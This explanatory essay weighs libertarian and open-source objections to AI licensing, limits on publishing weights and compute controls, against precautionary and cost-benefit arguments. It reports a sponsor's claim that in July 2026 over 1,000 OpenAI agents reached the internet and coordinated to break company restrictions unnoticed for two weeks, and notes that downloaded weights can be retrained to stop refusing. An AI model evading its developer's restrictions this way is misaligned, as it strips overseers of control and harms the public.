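# Libertarian and open-source critiques of centralized AI safety governance

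## What is being proposed, and who objects to it?

Proposals for centralized AI safety governance would let a public authority decide who may train, publish or run the most capable AI models. Supporters fear that such models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or that people will lose control of them. The libertarian and open-source critics are a loose coalition of programmers, free-market lawyers and economists, and technology investors, who often disagree with one another. Few of them deny that people can do harm with AI, but they reject central control as the remedy, and many consider it the larger danger.

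The argument reached practical politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency. By autumn 2026, Congress was considering a bill that goes much further than Altman's request, and the US government had already begun to hold back some models.

### Weights, compute and open release

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, training adjusts them repeatedly, and their final values determine what the model does. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

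Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Engineers count training compute in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word-pieces in the training text, and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion word-pieces, so the rule gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities.

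Developers give the public access to a model in one of two ways. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, or on those of a licensed host, and users send in requests. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, and that running the models as a service let it watch for misuse and act on it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Such a model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

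The developer of a closed model can suspend an account, repair a fault or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are out, none of these measures works, and no one can recall the file. Anyone who downloads it can switch off the filters and, with some cheap retraining, stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. In early 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week. Open-source advocates accept all of this, but they value the developer's loss of control because it means no company or government can later raise the price of the model, read what its users type, or turn it off.

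### Licences, limits on weights, controls on compute

In this debate, licensing means forbidding an activity unless an authority has first given permission. Asked at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license every project above a set level of capability and could later revoke the licence (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He also proposed safety tests before deployment and independent audits. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold, he said, should face lighter rules. He added that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023.

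Altman was softer in his written testimony, where he asked for "licensing or registration requirements". A firm that must register tells the government what it is doing but doesn't have to wait for approval, as it would for a licence. The industry was also divided. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that the law should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology, and that no new agency was necessary. When pressed, she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

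Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023), gave the idea its fullest early statement. A frontier model usually means one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time; the paper focuses on those that could seriously endanger public safety. It gives three reasons for treating such models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval, where a company must show test results before it sells. A licence to develop would apply earlier, on the ground that thieves can steal weights before release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. The closest precedents the paper identifies are the special certificates for experimental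 aircraft and the US register of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They conceded to their future critics that a regulator that knows less than the industry risks capture, and that even a competent one can strengthen dominant firms. Their proposed remedies included subsidies for small developers and waiting periods before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated. Much of the later dispute is about whether such remedies would work.

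Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, was an early supporter of the second instrument, limits on publishing weights. In Senate testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote, he wanted the government to be able to rule that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". *Certified Safe* (2024) lists him as a supporter of licensing too, along with Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, whose bipartisan framework would grant licences only to developers with programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting. A licensing law can restrict open release without mentioning it, for example by requiring developers to guard their weights against theft or monitor what users do, which they cannot do if anyone can download the weights.

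Controls on compute rely on the fact that frontier training needs many thousands of specialised chips in very large buildings, which are easier to find than a file. The bluntest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also stop exports of advanced chips to countries that lack protective laws of their own. A bill that Senator Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025 would instead have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, and would fine developers who refuse at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

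### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text three weeks later. It has not become law. It would combine the instruments in a single statute.

The bill's permanent part bans superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports two definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

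The temporary part is a pause on work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, Stan writes, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would have to file plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The threshold is not high by current standards. Llama 3.1, which Meta released for free download in July 2024, took nearly four times that much compute.

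The sponsors' main argument is that the developers have lost control and know it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some of the industry's own staff agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the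 most likely outcome of the present course.

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot be trusted to contain their models unaided, but they are weaker evidence for this remedy. Some people who want strong regulation have declined to back it. One is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sat beside Altman in 2023 and asked for safety reviews modeled on drug approval. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he still wants an AI agency and could accept a pause of some years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

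*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects to the bill's clause on "precursor" traits. Under that clause, no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of six listed abilities, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors themselves announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, then, the bill would outlaw products already in use because of their abilities rather than any harm they have done. This reading of the text is hard to rebut. The ban on possession also matters to open-source users, since it could apply to someone who had merely downloaded a model. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison and, according to *Reason*, cover reckless violations as well as intentional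 ones. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" that would cover only AI that designs better AI.

### Three groups of critics

Open-source advocates care most about being able to inspect, run and change the software they depend on. Jeremy Howard, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best known. Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that restricting powerful models gives power to whoever still controls them. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put defences in places other than the model. Many of these advocates accept regulation if it targets harmful uses and large companies.

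Classical liberals hold that the state should mainly protect persons, property and contracts under general rules, and libertarians hold a stricter form of this view. Both distrust officials' discretion to approve one applicant and refuse another. They prefer to let people build and use a new technology by default, unless someone shows it to be harmful. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised this default as "permissionless innovation".

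Accelerationists want above all to protect the speed of technical progress. They believe faster progress is the best policy for safety as well as wealth, because it brings cures and defences sooner. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths are a form of murder if an AI that was suppressed would have prevented them.

The coalition opposes licensing but disagrees about almost everything else. Open-source advocates tend to welcome antitrust action against the largest technology firms, while most libertarians see antitrust law as another discretionary power and trust new competitors to check those firms instead. Liability divides them more sharply. Classical liberals who oppose requiring permission in advance usually want courts to award damages afterwards, but programmers who give away models fear being held liable for harm caused by a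 stranger's modified copy. This fear drove much of the opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Libertarians object to export controls as barriers to trade, while accelerationists are divided. Some want to deny China advanced chips in order to win the AI race, and others think this only pushes China to make its own.

Some critics also have a financial stake. Meta gave away its Llama models while its rivals sold access to theirs, so it had reason to oppose rules that favoured closed models. Andreessen's firm has invested in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and in OpenAI. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, would lose business under limits on weights, and the chipmaker Nvidia would lose business under limits on chips. Academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable stake. Some supporters of licensing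 have interests of their own. Altman runs a company that would be among the first to get a licence, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*.

### The claims

Critics make three kinds of claims: that publishing weights is a constitutional right, that regulatory capture is likely, and that controls are too leaky to keep powerful models from anyone. People on both sides often answer one kind with evidence for another, but the likelihood of capture does not determine whether a permit rule is lawful, or vice versa. The last two claims are also in tension, because controls that leaky would seem unable to give anyone a monopoly. A critic who makes both has to argue that the controls would restrict law-abiding people but not others.

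Claims of principle, which call for legal and moral argument:

- People have a right to run the software they choose on machines they own.
- Publishing model weights is a form of speech, so a permit rule is censorship in advance.
- The law should punish harm done, and the state should bear the burden of proof before it forbids anything.

Claims of prediction, which call for the record of other licensed industries and of AI since 2023:

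- The largest AI companies would end up steering the agency that licenses them.
- Limits on weights and compute would concentrate power in a few firms and in the state.
- Delay would cost more, in lost cures and weaker defences, than it would save.
- Open models add little danger beyond what closed models and the internet already allow.

Claims of feasibility, which call for facts about technology and enforcement:

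- Controls will not work, because files copy easily, foreign developers will publish anyway, and better algorithms make any compute threshold obsolete.
- Courts, insurers, auditors and competing overseers could manage the serious risks without a licensing agency.

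## Should AI developers have to ask permission first?

A government that doesn't know whether a new AI model is dangerous still has to decide what the model's developer may do in the meantime. Permissionless innovation, the default that Thierer popularised, lets the developer go ahead. Under the precautionary principle, the developer must wait until someone, usually the developer, shows that the model is acceptably safe. The two defaults put the burden of proof on opposite parties. A licensing law adopts the precautionary default.

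### The case for not asking

*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) starts from the idea, taken from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, that people learn what is safe mainly by trying things. Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error". If nobody may act before knowing the outcome, nobody can act at all, and the hazards that a new product would have removed remain. Thierer applied this to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argues that designers revise algorithms all the time, so most failures will be mundane and hard to foresee. Rules written in advance will therefore forbid some harmless things and miss harmful ones that nobody imagined.

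Thierer next argues that requiring permission causes losses nobody sees, because a product that never existed has no customers to complain. His evidence in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) comes from American communications. The federal regulator used to hand out radio spectrum by licence. When an economist proposed auctions at a hearing in 1959, the room laughed at him, and the regulator adopted them only in the 1990s. Computing had no such regulator, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could launch their products without asking anyone. By 2021 the digital economy made up 10.3% of US output. This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of permission, because chips were also getting cheaper every year and the government had paid for much of the early internet. A faulty home computer in 1980 also couldn't have done damage on the scale that worries supporters of licensing.

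John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, explains in Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* that officials would tend to refuse permission too often because they get blamed for licensing a product that causes trouble but hear almost nothing about turning away a great invention. That bias is real, but there is also one in the opposite direction. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation, unlike its harms, tend to be concrete, immediate and easy for private parties to claim. A company can lobby for the revenue it expects next year, but the people its product will injure can't lobby against it because they don't yet know who they are.

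Thierer would use lawsuits, contract law, product recalls and consumer protection agencies to deal with harms after they occur. The law already treats most software this way, and few people want developers to need permits for products such as spreadsheets.

### Weak and strong precaution

Scholars have counted at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the weakest and strongest versions. The weak version, which hardly anyone disputes, holds only that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. The strong version holds that if an activity might do significant damage and the science is uncertain, it should be prohibited until evidence shows that the damage won't happen.

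Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing. A regulator might hold back a model because it could help someone design a pathogen, but the same model might help a laboratory design the vaccine, or help a hospital find a flaw in its software before criminals do. Nobody can prove that holding the model back is safe either, so a regulator who applied the strong version consistently could neither allow the release nor forbid it. Sunstein argues that people escape this contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks.

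In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the principle does nothing more extreme than shift the burden of proof. It doesn't require zero risk, and it lets regulators weigh trade-offs. Its main effect is to make firms study their products' hazards before anyone gets hurt.

Sachs has the stronger argument on licensing. A licensing law specifies who must prove what, and to whom, and it can require the agency to weigh a product's benefits as well as its dangers. Drug approval works this way, whatever one thinks of its record. Sunstein's objection refutes the strong precautionary principle as a general guide to every risk at once, but it doesn't refute particular rules that require sellers to show test results.

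The standard of proof is a harder problem, because nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. McGinnis points out that a model's abilities are hard to know before it exists, and ChatGPT surprised even its makers. So a licence to develop, the earlier of the two that Anderljung and colleagues described, could come close to a ban if the agency required proof of safety before training. For a licence to deploy, the developer can supply tests of the finished model, but that licence comes too late for models that cause trouble inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

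### If delay costs lives

Accelerationists think this discussion understates the harm of waiting. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which his firm a16z published, Marc Andreessen calls developing and spreading AI a moral obligation. He argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about, so a technology that adds to it will improve medicine, energy and wages. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and therefore calls suppressing it a form of murder.

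In the a16z essay, he goes through five common fears about AI and accepts one of them, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He replies that hacking the Pentagon and building a bioweapon are already crimes, and that the people whose job is to stop them can use AI too. He dismisses the fear that AI might itself turn on people, arguing that a program has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. That argument has held up poorly, because the OpenAI agents in Sanders and Casar's account got around the company's restrictions without being alive.

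In McGinnis's more careful version of the argument, AI itself protects against other disasters. He credits it with speeding up Covid vaccines and treatments and with making remote life bearable during the pandemic, and he expects it to help against climate change and asteroids. If so, slowing AI would raise the danger from those disasters. This is a good reason not to slow AI in general, but a weaker one for not reviewing a handful of the most powerful models, because everyone can keep using the others during the review.

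Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, accepts that delay does serious harm but thinks some kinds of progress are safer than others. In November 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay, "My techno-optimism", which proposes defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc". This means speeding up the technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and software whose security programmers can prove mathematically. The order in which inventions arrive matters a great deal. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which would have very different consequences in a world that had built a working missile shield first.

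Defensive accelerationism doesn't get rid of the permission question, though. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders benefit first only if somebody gives them early access and makes everyone else wait. Buterin has accepted stronger measures than most critics of central control would. In January 2025 he suggested, as a fallback, that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, which could authorize only all of the chips or none. This would still be a central off switch, but nobody could use it to favour one company over another.

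### What a review has to be worth

Delay has a cost and review has a benefit, and a short calculation puts them on the same scale. Let *p* be the chance that a model does some serious harm if its developer releases it without review, and *H* the size of that harm in dollars. Let *r* be the share of the expected harm that a review prevents, *B* the yearly benefit of the model, and *d* the delay in years. A review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *H* and costs *B* × *d*, so it pays if

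*p* × *r* × *H* > *B* × *d*.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *H* gives the break-even chance of harm, which is (*B* × *d*) ÷ (*r* × *H*).

This example assumes a benefit of $100 billion a year, a delay of six months, a potential harm of $10 trillion (the scale of a severe pandemic), and a review that prevents a fifth of that harm. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The delay costs $50 billion. If the harm were certain, the review would save $2 trillion. The review is therefore worth the delay if the chance of harm is higher than 2.5% ($50 billion divided by $2 trillion). The table changes one input at a time.

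| Change to the illustrative inputs | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% |
| Delay of about five weeks (0.1 years) | 0.5% |
| Delay of two years | 10% |
| Review prevents half of the harm | 1% |
| Review prevents a twentieth of the harm | 10% |
| Harm of $100 trillion | 0.25% |
| Harm of $1 trillion | 25% |
| Benefit of $20 billion a year | 0.5% |
| Benefit of $1 trillion a year | 25% |

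If the harm is only $200 billion, the review isn't worthwhile however likely the harm is, because it could save at most $40 billion and the delay costs $50 billion. Thierer is right about most products, because delaying them would also cost more than a review could save.

The deaths that Andreessen attributes to delaying AI belong in *B*. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion a year corresponds to about 7,700 lives, and a six-month delay to about 3,800. That would be a terrible loss, though a review could still be justified. But *B* should count only the benefit a new model adds beyond existing ones, which may be much less than the value of AI as a whole.

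For supporters of licensing, *r* is the weakest input, because reviewers may fail to find the danger, or an attacker may switch to a foreign model that nobody reviewed. Legislators have more control over *d* than over the other inputs. They could set a five-week deadline, after which the developer may release the model if the agency hasn't objected, and the break-even chance would fall by a factor of five.

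Even 2.5% is a high risk for a single model. If developers released ten such models in a year, with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22%. The calculation therefore supports reviewing the few models for which someone can make a serious case that the danger is that large, but it gives little support to a rule that makes every developer wait for permission.

Until someone shows otherwise, permissionless innovation treats *p* as zero and strong precaution treats it as too high. For an ordinary product, a wrong assumption does little harm and experience soon corrects it.

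### Mistakes nobody can take back

Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors. Thierer retells the story of Thomas Edison, who said of his 10,000 failed light bulbs that he had found 10,000 ways that didn't work. Edison could keep trying because each failure ruined only a bulb, but nobody can experiment that way with pandemics.

The remedies Thierer would apply after harm occurs have the same limit. No company could pay $10 trillion in damages, and once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, liability gives it no further reason to guard against a larger one. A regulator's recall order can't bring back published model weights. Criminal law doesn't deter people who expect to die. Nielsen mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried in the 1980s and 1990s to get weapons that would kill nearly everyone.

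Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 5% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $190 billion minus $50 billion, or $140 billion. Now suppose that waiting for tests would show for certain whether the model is harmful, but would reduce the value of a safe one by $20 billion. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, for an expected value of 95% of $180 billion, or $171 billion, which is $31 billion more than releasing it now.

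But if the developer can withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, and so limit the damage to $100 billion, releasing it now is worth $185 billion, which is more than waiting is worth. The right default for the same model can therefore depend on how its developer releases it. A closed model is closer to this second case, while an open-weight model is closer to the first, which is an uncomfortable result for open-source advocates.

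The value of keeping options open is also a reason not to pass laws hastily. McGinnis thought the threat from runaway AI was distant, and wanted regulators to wait until they knew more about it. Rules are hard to withdraw, too. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey finding that officials had never updated 68% of federal regulations. The obvious answer is to write an expiry date into the law, which nobody can do with a published model file.

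Thierer makes an exception for some irreversible harms, so he is closer to the supporters of licensing than his slogan suggests. *Permissionless Innovation* allows precaution against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and mentions the limits on owning uranium and bazookas. In 2022 he called precaution "the right default" for autonomous weapons. However, the book also requires the harm to be "highly probable", which can't be right for the largest harms. In the worked example, a review is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2.5%, a threshold far below "highly probable". Thierer also wants a cost-benefit analysis in every case, and here it would justify a review even when the harm doesn't meet that condition.

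Some critics answer that this kind of arithmetic would also justify absurd conclusions. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, tells regulators to avoid "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You are almost sure he is lying, but however small a chance you give him, he can name a reward so large that, multiplied by that chance, it is worth more than your wallet.

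A regulator is open to the same mugging if *H* is large enough. If human extinction is valued at $100 quadrillion, the break-even chance in the example falls to one in 400,000. No evidence about AI could distinguish that from one in 400 million, so the size of *H* determines the answer regardless of the evidence, and the charge is fair against arguments of this form.

The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to everyone who worries about catastrophe. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, and the researchers disagreed widely. But people insure their houses against much smaller chances, and that isn't usually considered a Pascal's mugging. Broughel himself wants governments to prioritize existential risks once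 someone has shown that they are large enough.

Accelerationists can make the same error with *B*. In his manifesto, Andreessen expects AI to drive growth without limit and looks forward to a population of 50 billion that then settles other planets. If accelerationists assign that future a large enough value, they can't justify any delay, however short.

Who should have to supply the evidence? Andreessen complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. Nielsen explains why it is hard for them to offer one. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the event that would have confirmed it. And sensible people don't publish detailed plans for killing everyone. These points are true, but they can't replace the missing evidence, because someone with a baseless fear could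 make them too.

Andreessen's complaint is much weaker for misuse, the one danger he accepts. Researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, and see which gets further with a dangerous task. Such a test produces evidence about *p* before release, if someone is required to run it.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the risk from AI comes from its use, not its development, so they want governments to focus mainly on use. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They argue that AI methods can improve suddenly but organisations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which looked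 accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Because adoption is slow, they think institutions should have time to adjust.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, whatever their source. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading apparently helped send share prices plunging within minutes, regulators introduced new curbs that halt trading when prices move too fast, but did not license trading algorithms one by one. The equivalent would be better disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment for biological attacks, and faster software repair for cyberattacks. They also want governments to spend money on reducing uncertainty, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a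 normal technology.

Resilience lowers *H* for every model, including foreign and stolen ones that no reviewer will see, and it doesn't delay anything. If better defences cut the harm in the example from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, the break-even chance would rise from 2.5% to 25%, and the case for review would mostly disappear. This is a better argument for permissionless innovation than any in Thierer or Andreessen.

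This argument depends on defences being ready in time, and the essay's account of slow adoption gives reason to doubt that they will be. An attacker with one working copy of a tool doesn't have to spend years reorganising around it, as a company does. The hospitals and water companies that would need these defences are among the organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt new technology slowly. A short delay before release could be worthwhile just to give them a head start.

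Narayanan and Kapoor support some regulation, and write that "we can and must" regulate highly consequential new uses of AI as they arise. A government that followed their advice about uncertainty could also require the largest developers to register, share their test results and report accidents. This would give it better estimates of *p*, with almost no effect on *d*, before it decided whether any developer should need permission.

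## Can a classical liberal accept state control of catastrophic AI risk?

A favourable cost-benefit calculation doesn't satisfy classical liberals, because they don't think a government may restrict people whenever the sums come out right. They ask first whether someone is violating someone else's rights. That question can favour intervention too, since people have a right not to be killed. The liberal case for controlling the most dangerous AI has four premises:

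1. No one may impose a serious risk of death on other people without their consent.
2. Some AI development or release does impose such a risk.
3. Lawsuits after the fact can't deter it.
4. The state can reduce the risk at a smaller cost to liberty, even counting the chance that it abuses its new powers.

Anyone who accepts all four should accept some state control, so a critic has to explain which one is false.

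### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of the view that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that damage to someone else, or "a definite risk of damage", takes an act out of the province of liberty.

But Mill thought the power to prevent crime was far more open to abuse than the power to punish it. Almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier, so a government allowed to forbid whatever helps criminals could forbid nearly everything.

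Mill's example was poison. If people used it only for murder, the state could ban it, but it also has honest uses. Mill rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because a certificate would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller writes down the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. The register would take an honest buyer only a few minutes and would provide evidence if a buyer poisoned someone.

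A company that rents out chips or sells access to a closed model could keep the kind of register Mill proposed for sellers of poison. This would work badly for open-weight models, because most of their users never deal with a seller. A register also deters only people who fear punishment, and it does nothing to prevent unintended damage. Mill could prefer keeping records to requiring permission partly because a poisoner kills only a few people at a time.

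Mill also wrote that if a bridge is only possibly unsafe, officials should warn a man who wants to cross it and then let him go. That doesn't help AI developers, because the man on the bridge is risking only his own life.

### How much risk is too much?

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considers letting people do whatever they like to others, provided they pay full compensation afterwards. He rejects the idea because people would live in fear. If a man announced that he might break your arm next month and pay you $2,000 for it, you would dread it all month, even if the money fully made up for the injury. Everyone else living under such a rule would be afraid too, and most of them would never be compensated, because nobody would actually break their arms. Nozick concludes that the state may forbid such acts outright.

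The state can't forbid every act that might hurt somebody, or nobody could run a train or dig a mine. Nozick shows that believers in natural rights can't solve this by multiplying the chance of harm by its size and forbidding anything above a fixed value. They hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed value can't be more than a penny. US transport regulators value a life at $13 million, and at that figure the rule would forbid any act with more than a one-in-1.3-billion chance of killing someone. Nozick admitted that he had no satisfactory alternative.

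This gap matters for AI because a large risk can be small for each person. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, but with 8 billion people alive, each person's chance of dying is one in 80,000, about a tenth of an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. Someone who judges the risk person by person could conclude that the developer wrongs nobody. A 1% chance of extinction is different because it gives every person a 1% chance of dying.

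Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks. For example, I accept the danger from your car because you accept the danger from mine. This argument fits frontier AI poorly, because a few companies create the risk and almost nobody else can impose a similar one in return. People can benefit from AI without having agreed to its risks, so developers can't establish consent by answering that everyone shares in the benefits.

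Nozick also thought that the people a ban protects sometimes owe compensation to those it restricts. If the state forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, the people made safer should help pay for his taxis, because driving is a normal part of life and losing it puts him at a serious disadvantage. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process and has other ways to make money. An AI company barred from training one dangerous model is in the manufacturer's position. Someone who loses an open model that he ran privately at home has a better claim to compensation, though free access to a closed model wouldn't restore his privacy.

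### The view that only aggression counts

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, denied that risk alone ever justifies force. In a chapter replying to Nozick, republished by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he argued that people may use force only against someone directly engaged in an overt act of aggression. If fear of "risky" activities were enough, he argued, there would be no limit to what force could be used against. The state could ban alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes, and it could lock up whole groups of young people with high crime rates until they grew older.

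In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard applied this test to weapons. Owning a gun isn't an assault, but pointing it at someone is. Once harm had been done, he was stricter than most courts and wanted people to pay for any physical harm they caused, however careful they had been. On his view, the state could stop someone who had begun to attack others with the help of an AI model, but it couldn't stop the developer from training or publishing the model, whatever the odds of disaster.

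Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, sides with Rothbard. Warren draws a bright line between an armed robber trying to enter a house, who has begun an attack, and a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, whose meeting only makes an attack more likely. But Warren concedes in a footnote that this line doesn't obviously allow a ban on drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". That is a large concession for AI policy, because supporters of licensing see frontier training as a dangerous science experiment. Like AI developers, drunk drivers don't intend to hurt anyone, yet almost everyone thinks the police should stop them before they crash.

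Rothbard himself had trouble applying his ban on aggression consistently. He called industrial pollution aggression, but as the philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, an absolute ban on aggression would also forbid blowing smoke near a stranger. Rothbard later required victims of invisible pollutants to prove actual harm, which according to the economist Bryan Caplan, in his *Bet On It Book Club*, undid the absolute ban in practice. In a 1963 essay, "War, Peace, and the State", Rothbard condemned the very existence of nuclear weapons because they can't be aimed only at the guilty. If merely having a weapon can be wrong for that reason, then wrongdoing doesn't always require an overt act.

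### Bombs, laboratories, aeroplanes and textbooks

Whether AI imposes the kind of risk a liberal may forbid depends partly on which other dangerous things it resembles. Liberal societies treat such things differently from one another, as four familiar cases show.

| | Worst plausible harm | Can it cause a disaster by accident? | Honest private uses | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private nuclear weapon | A destroyed city | Yes | Almost none | Ban |
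| Pathogen laboratory | A pandemic | Yes | Research, vaccines | Registration and inspection |
| Private aeroplane | A crash that kills dozens | Yes, on that scale | Travel, business | Licence for the pilot, certificate for the aircraft |
| Chemistry textbook | A poisoning or a homemade bomb | Hardly | Education | None |

Nearly everyone who uses a publicly available AI model does so for honest purposes, so no such model is much like the nuclear weapon. The ban on possession in the Sanders-Casar bill nevertheless treats some models that way. A weak model that repeats what is already in libraries is like the textbook. A stronger one that finds a beginner's mistakes and explains how to fix them is more like a private tutor, and measuring how much this helps a would-be killer requires experiments rather than philosophical argument.

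The risk from AI agents is most like the risk from a laboratory, which can leak even if everyone inside means well. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. OpenAI agents leaked in this way when they got onto the internet in July 2026. Liberal societies already license some activities, such as flying aeroplanes, whose worst accidents are far smaller than a pandemic.

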